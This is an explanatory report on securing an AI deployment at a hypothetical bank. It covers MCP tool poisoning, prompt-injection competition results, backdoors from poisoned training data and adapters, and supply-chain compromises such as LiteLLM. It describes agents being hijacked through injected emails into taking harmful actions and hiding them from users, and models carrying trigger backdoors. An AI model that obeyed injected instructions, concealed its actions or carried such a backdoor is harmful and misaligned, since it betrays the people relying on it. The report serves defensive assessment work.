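To find a risk like this, an assessor has to ask who stores each token, what it gives access to, when it expires and whether anyone would notice a bulk export. At the bank, the assessor should start with the payment software's new summary feature. If the vendor's servers hold a token that can read customers' e-mails, an intruder at the vendor can read them too, however well the bank protects its assistant.

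### Tool protocols and plug-ins

Developers once wrote a separate connection for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a common format, so an AI application can use any tool that supports it. As Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design*, a program called an MCP server offers the tools. When an application connects, the server sends each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call, and the tool's result goes back into the prompt.

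A server's owner can therefore pass text to the model through a tool's description as well as its result. Hiding instructions in a description is called tool poisoning. An owner can also offer a harmless server, wait for people to approve it and then make it malicious, which is called a rug pull. MCP servers are also ordinary software, often on the open internet, and can have the usual security flaws.

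The German web host Mittwald suffered an ordinary breach in autumn 2026 through its MCP server, which let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) sets out the timeline. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, posed as a normal customer from 23 October, and exploited the flaw on 27 October, minutes after registering another account. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and shut the server down. By then the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026). A second attack followed on the night before 12 November.

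The security engineer Marc David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that the attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A session token keeps a user logged in, so whoever holds it can skip the password. As with Drift, the attacker exploited the connection, and nobody has reported that a model was deceived. Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, because some steps came only seconds apart, but Martin notes that conventional scripts are just as fast.

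Other attackers publish malicious servers and wait for people to install them. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* describes how, in 2025, one changed line in postmark-mcp, an e-mail plug-in with 1,500 downloads a week, sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. More recently, fake servers on GitHub posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They started their malware before the agent made its first tool call, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), so an approval step for tool calls would have come too late.

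In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them, finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth to check who was connecting. That figure may overstate the problem, because some servers offer only public information and others may check users in another way. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls, which is harder to excuse.

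Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign of hurried deployment without security review. Many may have been experiments, in which case the sample is less informative about the servers that a bank would buy from an established supplier.

Large organisations make similar mistakes, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account of how all four had to fix a server-side request forgery flaw. In this kind of attack, an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one inside a private network. The last step of EchoLeak also depended on a server that fetched what an outsider asked for.

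*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took the opposite approach to Padilla, examining source code without contacting any live server. The study covered all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner flagged 11.1% for at least one high-severity weakness. Kraishan checked a sample of the findings by hand, found that only 56% were real, and corrected the estimate to about 7.6%. Automated scans can therefore overstate how common weaknesses are. For command injection, only 7 of 42 flagged cases were real.

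Kraishan's more important finding for an assessor is that servers change after they are published. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, about half had changed their advertised description, software packages or address, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most moves were probably innocent, such as a switch to a new hosting company. But the protocol doesn't alert users who have already installed the server, and the registry keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves, so a review of a plug-in can go out of date without anyone at the bank knowing. A server's star rating on GitHub is little help in choosing one, because it only weakly predicted fewer serious findings.

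Many servers share the official software kits, so a flaw in one kit can affect many of them. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) covers a flaw that the project fixed in September. On 20 October the project published five more advisories, for its TypeScript kit. One flaw could send a client's answers to another client, and another made servers accept tokens issued for a different service. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) warns that three of the five require developers to change their own code as well as install the update. A scan that only compares version numbers would miss a server that has the update but not the code changes.

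The protocol also keeps changing. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) cautions that older servers may not have kept up, so the assessor should ask which version of the rules each server follows.

### How often does indirect injection succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement of these attacks. In a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail, a file or a web page, and used it to try to make the agent take a specific harmful action. To succeed, the attack also had to make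 the agent hide the action in its final answer. In one scenario, the goal was to make an agent sorting e-mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and no model resisted every attack. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, followed by two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

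| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the rerun attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning switched on | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 16% |

The rerun rates are higher because every attack in the collection had already worked on some model. The gap between the two Gemini models shows how much the rate can change in one generation. All these models have successors, so a buyer shouldn't treat the figures as scores for current products.

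More capable models weren't reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against one as against the other. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Several of the companies whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, but participants saw only anonymous model names, which limits the risk of favouritism.

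Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates may be too low for a deployment like the bank's, because they exclude attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it, and an attacker has little need to hide when nobody reads the assistant's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in roughly half of those.

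Attacks also carried over between models, mostly in one direction. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. An assessor who tried only those on a commercial model like the bank's could easily get a clean result even if the model were vulnerable to other attacks.

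### Defences and their costs

Even the lowest attack success rate in the competition was above zero, and an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend defences in the surrounding system as well as better-trained models. Each defence makes the assistant less useful in some way. The drawbacks below are estimates for the imaginary bank.

Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, does the most to limit damage. At the bank, ordinary code should confirm who the customer is before the model runs, and then open only that customer's notes. No e-mail, however worded, could then retrieve another customer's notes. The drawback is that people with unusual requests, such as those writing from a new address or about a spouse's account, would get a request for identification instead of an answer.

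The same principle applies to tokens. Drift's tokens would have been less useful to a thief if they had given access to fewer records and expired sooner. When short-lived tokens expire, however, connections break and staff have to approve them again.

A stronger measure is to keep untrusted content away from the part of the system that acts. A model without tools could read the customer's e-mail and fill in a form with the type of request, the date and the amount. The rest of the system would work from the form and never process the e-mail. If the form accepts only dates, numbers and fixed choices, it cannot carry an injected instruction. The attacker can still lie about the amount, so the bank also needs to check its ledger. Developers will be tempted to add a free-text box for "other details", which would let injected instructions through again.

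This separation probably reduces usefulness the most. A form can handle a card fee charged twice, but not a customer who explains a death in the family and asks three questions at once. Staff would have to handle those messages, which may be the ones the bank most wanted help with. Filters that look for injections reduce usefulness much less and are worth having, but the EchoLeak attack got past one with text addressed to a person instead of a machine.

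Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse. The assessor should check the approval screen as well as the policy. The screen needs to show the amount, the destination and the original e-mail, because a full log of the agent's actions is usually too long to check properly. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 300 drafts a day, the bank pays for ten hours of work. The bank could approve small refunds automatically, but attackers would then request small refunds, so it would also need a limit on the daily total.

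Limits on outbound links would be less disruptive. The assistant could send plain text without images, link only to the bank's own site, and reply only to the address on the customer's file. Customers would lose some convenience, such as a link to a courier's tracking page. The assessor should test every site on the approved list, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved site that would fetch other addresses. These limits don't stop the assistant from including another customer's notes in an ordinary reply, so they can't replace the restriction on which notes it may open.

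Kraishan recommends pinning plug-ins, which means fixing the approved version so that later changes don't take effect unnoticed. The bank would review each update before accepting it. That takes staff time and delays urgent repairs such as those to the MCP kits, so the bank needs a fast way to approve security fixes. Pinning also works poorly when someone else runs the server, because they can change the code without changing its description. For a tool that moves money, the bank would do better to run the server itself.

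## What can be compromised in the models, data and software a deployment is built from?

Pinning a plug-in protects the bank against later changes, but also preserves anything wrong with the version it approved. The same problem affects the whole supply chain, which is all the third-party data, model files and software the bank builds on. An attacker who tampers with one of these can reach many organisations at once.

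The bank never sees the weights of its hosted model (the numbers set in training), so it cannot check them. Suppose it also adopts the idea of a second model that only reads e-mails and fills in a form. If it downloads a model that anyone may use and runs it on its own machines to keep customers' messages in house, it has much more to check.

| Component | What an attacker could change | What the bank could check |
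|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add documents that teach the model a backdoor | The developer's account of its sources and filters |
| Base weights | Alter the numbers, or publish a doctored copy under a similar name | The publisher's account and the file's hash |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Add a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals | Who trained it, on what data, and how test results change with it |
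| Tokenizer and loading code | Change the text the model receives, or run a program on the bank's machine | The files themselves, which people can read |
| Model hub | Replace files or steal users' access tokens | Hashes from the first download, and recent account activity |
| Serving software | Use a flaw to run commands or read prompts | Version, published flaws and exposure to the network |
| Gateway library | Publish a release that steals keys | Exact version, hash and age of the release |

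### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of this text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text. They ran every combination three times,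 training 72 models in total.

A poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The team also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

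This is strong evidence against relying on the size of a training set for protection, but it doesn't show that anyone could put a working backdoor into a finished commercial model. Developers give a base model further training to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent take a particular action might need more examples. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models available for download.

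The bank can ask the developer how it sourced and filtered the training text, but is unlikely to get the text itself, and would struggle to find 250 bad documents in it even if it did. The reader model's design protects the bank better, because gibberish would not fit the form the model fills in and the ledger check would catch an invented overcharge. A backdoor could still make the model put a genuine complaint in the wrong category, so the bank should have staff check a sample of completed forms against the e-mails.

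### Backdoors in weights and adapters

An attacker can download a popular model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result under a similar name, which is easier than poisoning the original training data. The bank can rule out a doctored copy by downloading the weights from the developer's own account and comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint, with the one the developer published. This often fails in practice because many users prefer a compressed copy that fits on cheaper machines. A stranger may have made that copy, and its hash never matches the original's. The bank would do better to download the original weights and compress them itself.

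Adapters need the same care. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights, produced by fine-tuning the model for a particular job, such as reading banking correspondence. It can add a backdoor to a clean base model. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defences for adapters that include scans, signed updates and safety regression tests, which repeat the base model's safety tests after the change. Regression tests should reveal an adapter that has weakened the model's refusals in general, but would probably miss one that does so only after a trigger.

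Trial and error is very unlikely to find a trigger. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, and even a similar phrase usually failed to set off the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than 30,000 years.

Scanners for model weights therefore look for indirect signs, such as unusual internal activity or a short input that changes the output far more than it should. A scanner's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of those ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. It would flag nine models with backdoors and about a hundred without, so only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor.

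A clean result from this hypothetical scanner would be more useful, because it would reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand. But the 90% detection rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor in the scanner's trials, which researchers usually plant themselves. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could also keep adjusting a backdoor until it passed.

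Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment, the effect faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, and the rate varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The bank could not count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor it didn't know about.

### Model files that run code

Model weights are only numbers, but for years developers usually saved them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function that the file's author has chosen. A malicious file can therefore run a program as soon as someone loads it, with all of that person's access to the machine.

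The safetensors format, developed by the model hub Hugging Face, has no such instructions. The file begins with a list of the names, types, sizes and positions of the blocks of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. Recent versions of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building and running models, also limit by default what a pickle file can call. This makes pickle files safer to load, but safetensors files are easier to trust because they contain nothing to run.

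Safetensors protects the bank's machine from the weights file. It has no effect on a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

A downloaded model comes with other files besides its weights, including a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens the model reads, and a template, which combines the system prompt and the user's message into one input. If an attacker swapped two digits in the tokenizer, the bank's reader could misread every amount containing them, even though the hash of the weights was correct. An altered template could add a sentence to every prompt. These files are short and readable, so the bank should compare them with the developer's originals and record a hash for each.

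Some models also need custom Python code to load. Loading software generally asks for permission before running this code, but the safeguard can fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, a library used mostly for image-generating models, that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The bank should therefore keep its loading software up to date and first open each new model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

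### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many organisations get all these files from Hugging Face, so an intruder there could in principle alter models for very many users. In July 2026 the company found an intrusion into part of its production systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content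 the intruder accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges, held in five datasets.

A user who had recorded hashes before July could check the company's assurance independently by downloading the same files again and comparing their hashes. Users without records had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation or on hashes from the model's developer. Organisations that publish their own models on the hub also had to look for changes they hadn't made, since a thief with a stolen write-access token could upload files in their name.

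### Flaws in serving software

Serving software, which loads the model and answers requests from other programs, is ordinary code, as are the agent frameworks and other libraries around the model. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied how such software fails. They searched GitHub's database of security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages, and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components.

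The most common weakness was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, with 24 advisories. Unsafe deserialization and one category of command injection had 22 each. Deserialization, which rebuilds an object from stored or transmitted data, is what makes pickle files dangerous. The advisories include a case in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models, so the bank's existing code reviewers and scanners should recognise most of these flaws.

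They then randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that affected packages with a clear or possible role in language-model systems. Two people labelled these using the risks in OWASP's 2025 list. They labelled 44 advisories as supply-chain risks, 20 as excessive agency and 18 as prompt injection. Thirty-seven advisories received more than one label.

OWASP's supply-chain category covers vulnerable components as well as sabotaged ones, so it would include an accidental mistake in a shared library. On that reading, nearly any flaw in an open-source package could qualify, so the 44% doesn't measure how many flaws attackers planted. It still suggests that a bank that tests only its own code and prompts will miss many flaws.

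About one in five of the 295 advisories had no fix when the team collected the data. In those cases, the bank would have to switch off the affected feature, block network access to it or replace the package. In six of the supply-chain cases, software connected to a language model failed to check who was calling an important function. A firewall rule that lets only the bank's own application reach the serving software would reduce that risk considerably.

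### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a real library that does the same job as the gateway library in the bank's assistant. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and do so 15 to 20 million times in a typical week.

The attack on it began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers stole a privileged token from the Trivy project in late February. The project replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on a Trivy add-on for GitHub's build service, so projects set to use an old, trusted version received the attackers' code instead.

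Dholakia and Jaff (2026), whose company maintains the LiteLLM library, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that every build of LiteLLM ran Trivy without fixing its version. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI.

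Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent any they found to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the company, where an engineer investigated. A code editor plug-in had installed LiteLLM on that machine as a dependency. FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI, but somebody closed the public discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Anyone who looked there for news could have concluded that the problem was minor.

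Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. A follow-up, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer window roughly explains the higher download count, since the rates are about 1,000 and 800 a minute. PyPI ran the quarantine, so its figure probably deserves more weight, but nobody has reconciled the three. The widest window is the safest choice for an organisation checking its own logs. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that day to check which version they received.

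The number of downloads is not the number of victims, either, because one company's build system can download a package hundreds of times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026). An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unconfirmed reports suggest that this included customers' datasets. If so, a compromised package near the end of the supply chain exposed training data from its start.

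Whether an organisation was exposed depended largely on how it had specified its dependencies. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Most set only a minimum version or none. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were not affected because the image listed an exact version of each dependency.

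If the bank's gateway had installed version 1.82.8, the attackers could have taken the key to its supplier account and any other credentials on the same machine, perhaps including the one for the refund tool. The bank would have had to replace the stolen credentials as well as remove the package, because they would have kept working until then.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can establish

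Any change to a file changes its hash, and with a modern algorithm such as SHA-256 there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. PyPI advises application developers to keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that the installer refuses anything else. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because the code behind a version number can be changed. The Trivy attackers pointed existing version tags at different code, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases. Aqua Security now recommends referring to code on GitHub by its full commit hash.

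A hash shows only that a file is the same as before. If the bank had created its lock file during the attack, the bank would have locked in the malware. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, such as refusing any package less than three days old, to give other people time to find problems. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent repairs, so PyPI advises pairing a cooldown with a vulnerability scan that lets security updates through. A cooldown also depends on someone else installing the new version first and noticing the problem.

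A digital signature confirms both who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This works for model weights and packages. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0, the first release after the attack.

A valid signature shows where a model came from but not whether it is safe. A developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor. A thief who has the signing key, or controls the system that signs releases, can also produce valid signatures. The Trivy attackers published their malicious scanner through the project's own release system, so an automatic signature from that system would have made the scanner look more trustworthy.

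A provenance record describes how a file was made, including its source code and build process. PyPI supports this through digital attestations, which link a package to the workflow that published it. They work with Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Trusted Publishers would have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because the shared environment would have held no long-lived PyPI credential to steal. FutureSearch argues that it would have prevented the attack, but a compromised tool running inside the publishing step might still be able to use the short-lived credential. LiteLLM has since adopted the system and is separating its security scans from its release process.

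Even without an attestation, a buyer could have noticed that neither malicious version had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. After the attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by comparing each package with the source code. A bank could automate the same comparison for the few packages that handle its most valuable keys.

A useful provenance record for a model would list the base model, the datasets, the fine-tuning steps and the people or systems that carried them out. If the record showed that an adapter's training data came from an anonymous upload, the bank would have a good reason to reject the adapter. But the bank could not use the record to determine whether 250 of the documents in a web-scale dataset were poisoned.

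### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, can describe models and datasets as well as software. For the bank's reader, the list should include the base model, adapter, tokenizer, serving software and gateway library, each with its version, supplier and hash. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend bills of materials alongside signed files, dependency scans and reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if independent people can build the same source code and get an identical file.

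A complete list is most useful after an incident. On 24 March, a bank that had one could have searched it for LiteLLM and found every affected system within minutes, including those where LiteLLM was installed as a dependency of another package. Without one, staff would have had to search machine by machine while the stolen keys still worked.

The list has to describe what is installed. A file that specifies LiteLLM "1.80 or later" doesn't show whether a machine received 1.82.6 or 1.82.8, so the bank should generate its list from the finished system. It should also ask suppliers which tools they use to build their software. Trivy was not part of the LiteLLM package, so an ordinary bill of materials for LiteLLM would not have included it.

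## How can a buyer assess a model supplier it cannot inspect?

The bank's bill of materials lists the hosted model by name and version number but without a hash, because the bank never receives the model file. The bank has to judge the supplier from documents, outside tests and its own tests. The supplier writes most of the documents, and few outside tests cover the exact service the bank will use.

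### What the bank can find out

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and how it performed in safety tests. This may be the most detailed account a buyer gets, but the developer chooses what to include. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them secret, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. These figures measure capability, but a supplier can be just as selective in reporting security results.

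Some developers also cite outside tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The organiser, Gray Swan, had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, so a buyer can ask for a recent result. Other models come with no public assessment. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news report on Chinese developers, counts only nine public pre-launch risk assessments among 857 releases. Even a candid system card doesn't show how the model will behave with the bank's own prompt, tools and customers.

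A security certificate or audit report covers the supplier's organisation. Under the international standard ISO 27001, an outside body certifies that a company manages information security systematically. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether the company's controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful because a supplier with poorly secured staff accounts could leak every customer's prompts. But the bank should check the scope, which may leave out the service it rents and often excludes the supplier's own vendors. Auditors also don't normally send the model hostile e-mails, so the bank still won't know how easily such an e-mail could manipulate it.

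The bank can ask the supplier its remaining questions, such as how long it keeps prompts, whether it trains on them and which employees can read them. The bank can rely more on answers in the contract than on answers in a sales questionnaire, because a false answer in the contract may give it a legal claim. EU law requires some of these terms for financial firms. The bank still can't see whether the supplier deletes a prompt on the promised day.

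The bank's own tests are black-box tests, in which testers send inputs and study the outputs without seeing inside the model. They cover the model behind the bank's own prompt, tools and filters, which no document can do. The bank can send a few hundred hostile e-mails, count the bad drafts and repeat the test whenever it likes. It won't learn from these tests who reads the prompts, and it is very unlikely to find a backdoor.

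Black-box tests can also check which model is answering. This matters most to organisations that buy through a reseller, which could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares the limits of a suspect service's knowledge with those of the developer's official service. Across 16 services, the test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of an unchanged model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs only the suspect service's text output, but the auditor must have the model's weights for comparison, which rules it out for closed models.

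These tests can also flag legitimate changes. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed. These methods help little if the developer itself changes the model, because the bank then has no official version to compare with. To detect such a change, the bank needs its own record of the model's answers from the day it approved the model.

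### Government comparisons

When an outside body evaluates a model, the supplier does not choose the tests. CAISI, part of NIST, has published some of the most detailed security comparisons between suppliers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published the assessments below under its old name. In them, "agent hijacking" means indirect prompt injection against an agent.

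The best-known comparison is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that attacks to steal two-factor login codes succeeded 37% of the time against DeepSeek and 4% against the American models. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

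Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates", which made it easy to dismiss as politics. Hartford, who develops open models that lack the usual refusals, did so at length in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objects that nobody can reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, that the evaluation left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's China-based service and running a downloaded copy.

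These objections are partly right. Secret tests stop developers from training on the answers, but buyers have to trust the tester. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. Hartford is also right that a downloaded copy doesn't have to send anything to China, and that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor. But hijacking doesn't depend on where the model runs. If the bank ran an easily hijacked model on its own machines, the assistant could still e-mail case notes to an attacker through the bank's mailbox.

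The newest public comparison with hijacking results, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), addresses some of the criticism by including several open-weight models. CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and hid attacks in invented e-mails, calendar events and documents to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For every combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. This imitates an attacker who prepares. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company.

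CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it provides weaker evidence, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

The way CAISI ran the models also affects the comparison. It tested the American models with their suppliers' filters and the open-weight models without any added filters. Buyers get the models this way by default, but some of the American advantage may come from filters that a buyer could add to an open-weight model. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights and warns that hosted versions may give different results, particularly on security. A customer of Z.ai's own service therefore can't rely on the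 GLM-5.2 result.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily attackers can hijack it. GLM-5.2 did well, and the model with the highest attack success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition was American. A buyer needs hijacking results for the particular model, and these are scarce. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well the model could attack computer systems, not how easily an attacker could hijack it.

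More results may not come soon, so the bank should not count on finding a current government score for the model it rents. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political influence over its findings, while others hope for more money and prominence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

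### When the service changes, leaks or disappears

A version name normally identifies one set of weights, but the serving software, hardware and filters also affect the answers. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic introduced new serving software, and for 56.5 hours Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) quotes the company's notice, which mentions malformed responses and problems with tool calls. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and that several bugs overlapped. Anthropic added another affected model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), as late as 12 September. If the supplier needed weeks to establish the extent of the problem, its customers had little chance of doing so from outside.

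A product built around a model can change independently of the model. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, work worse for some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't match. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the changes also affected the company's kit for building agents, but not its API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses. A buyer should therefore record whether it depends on the product, the kit or the API.

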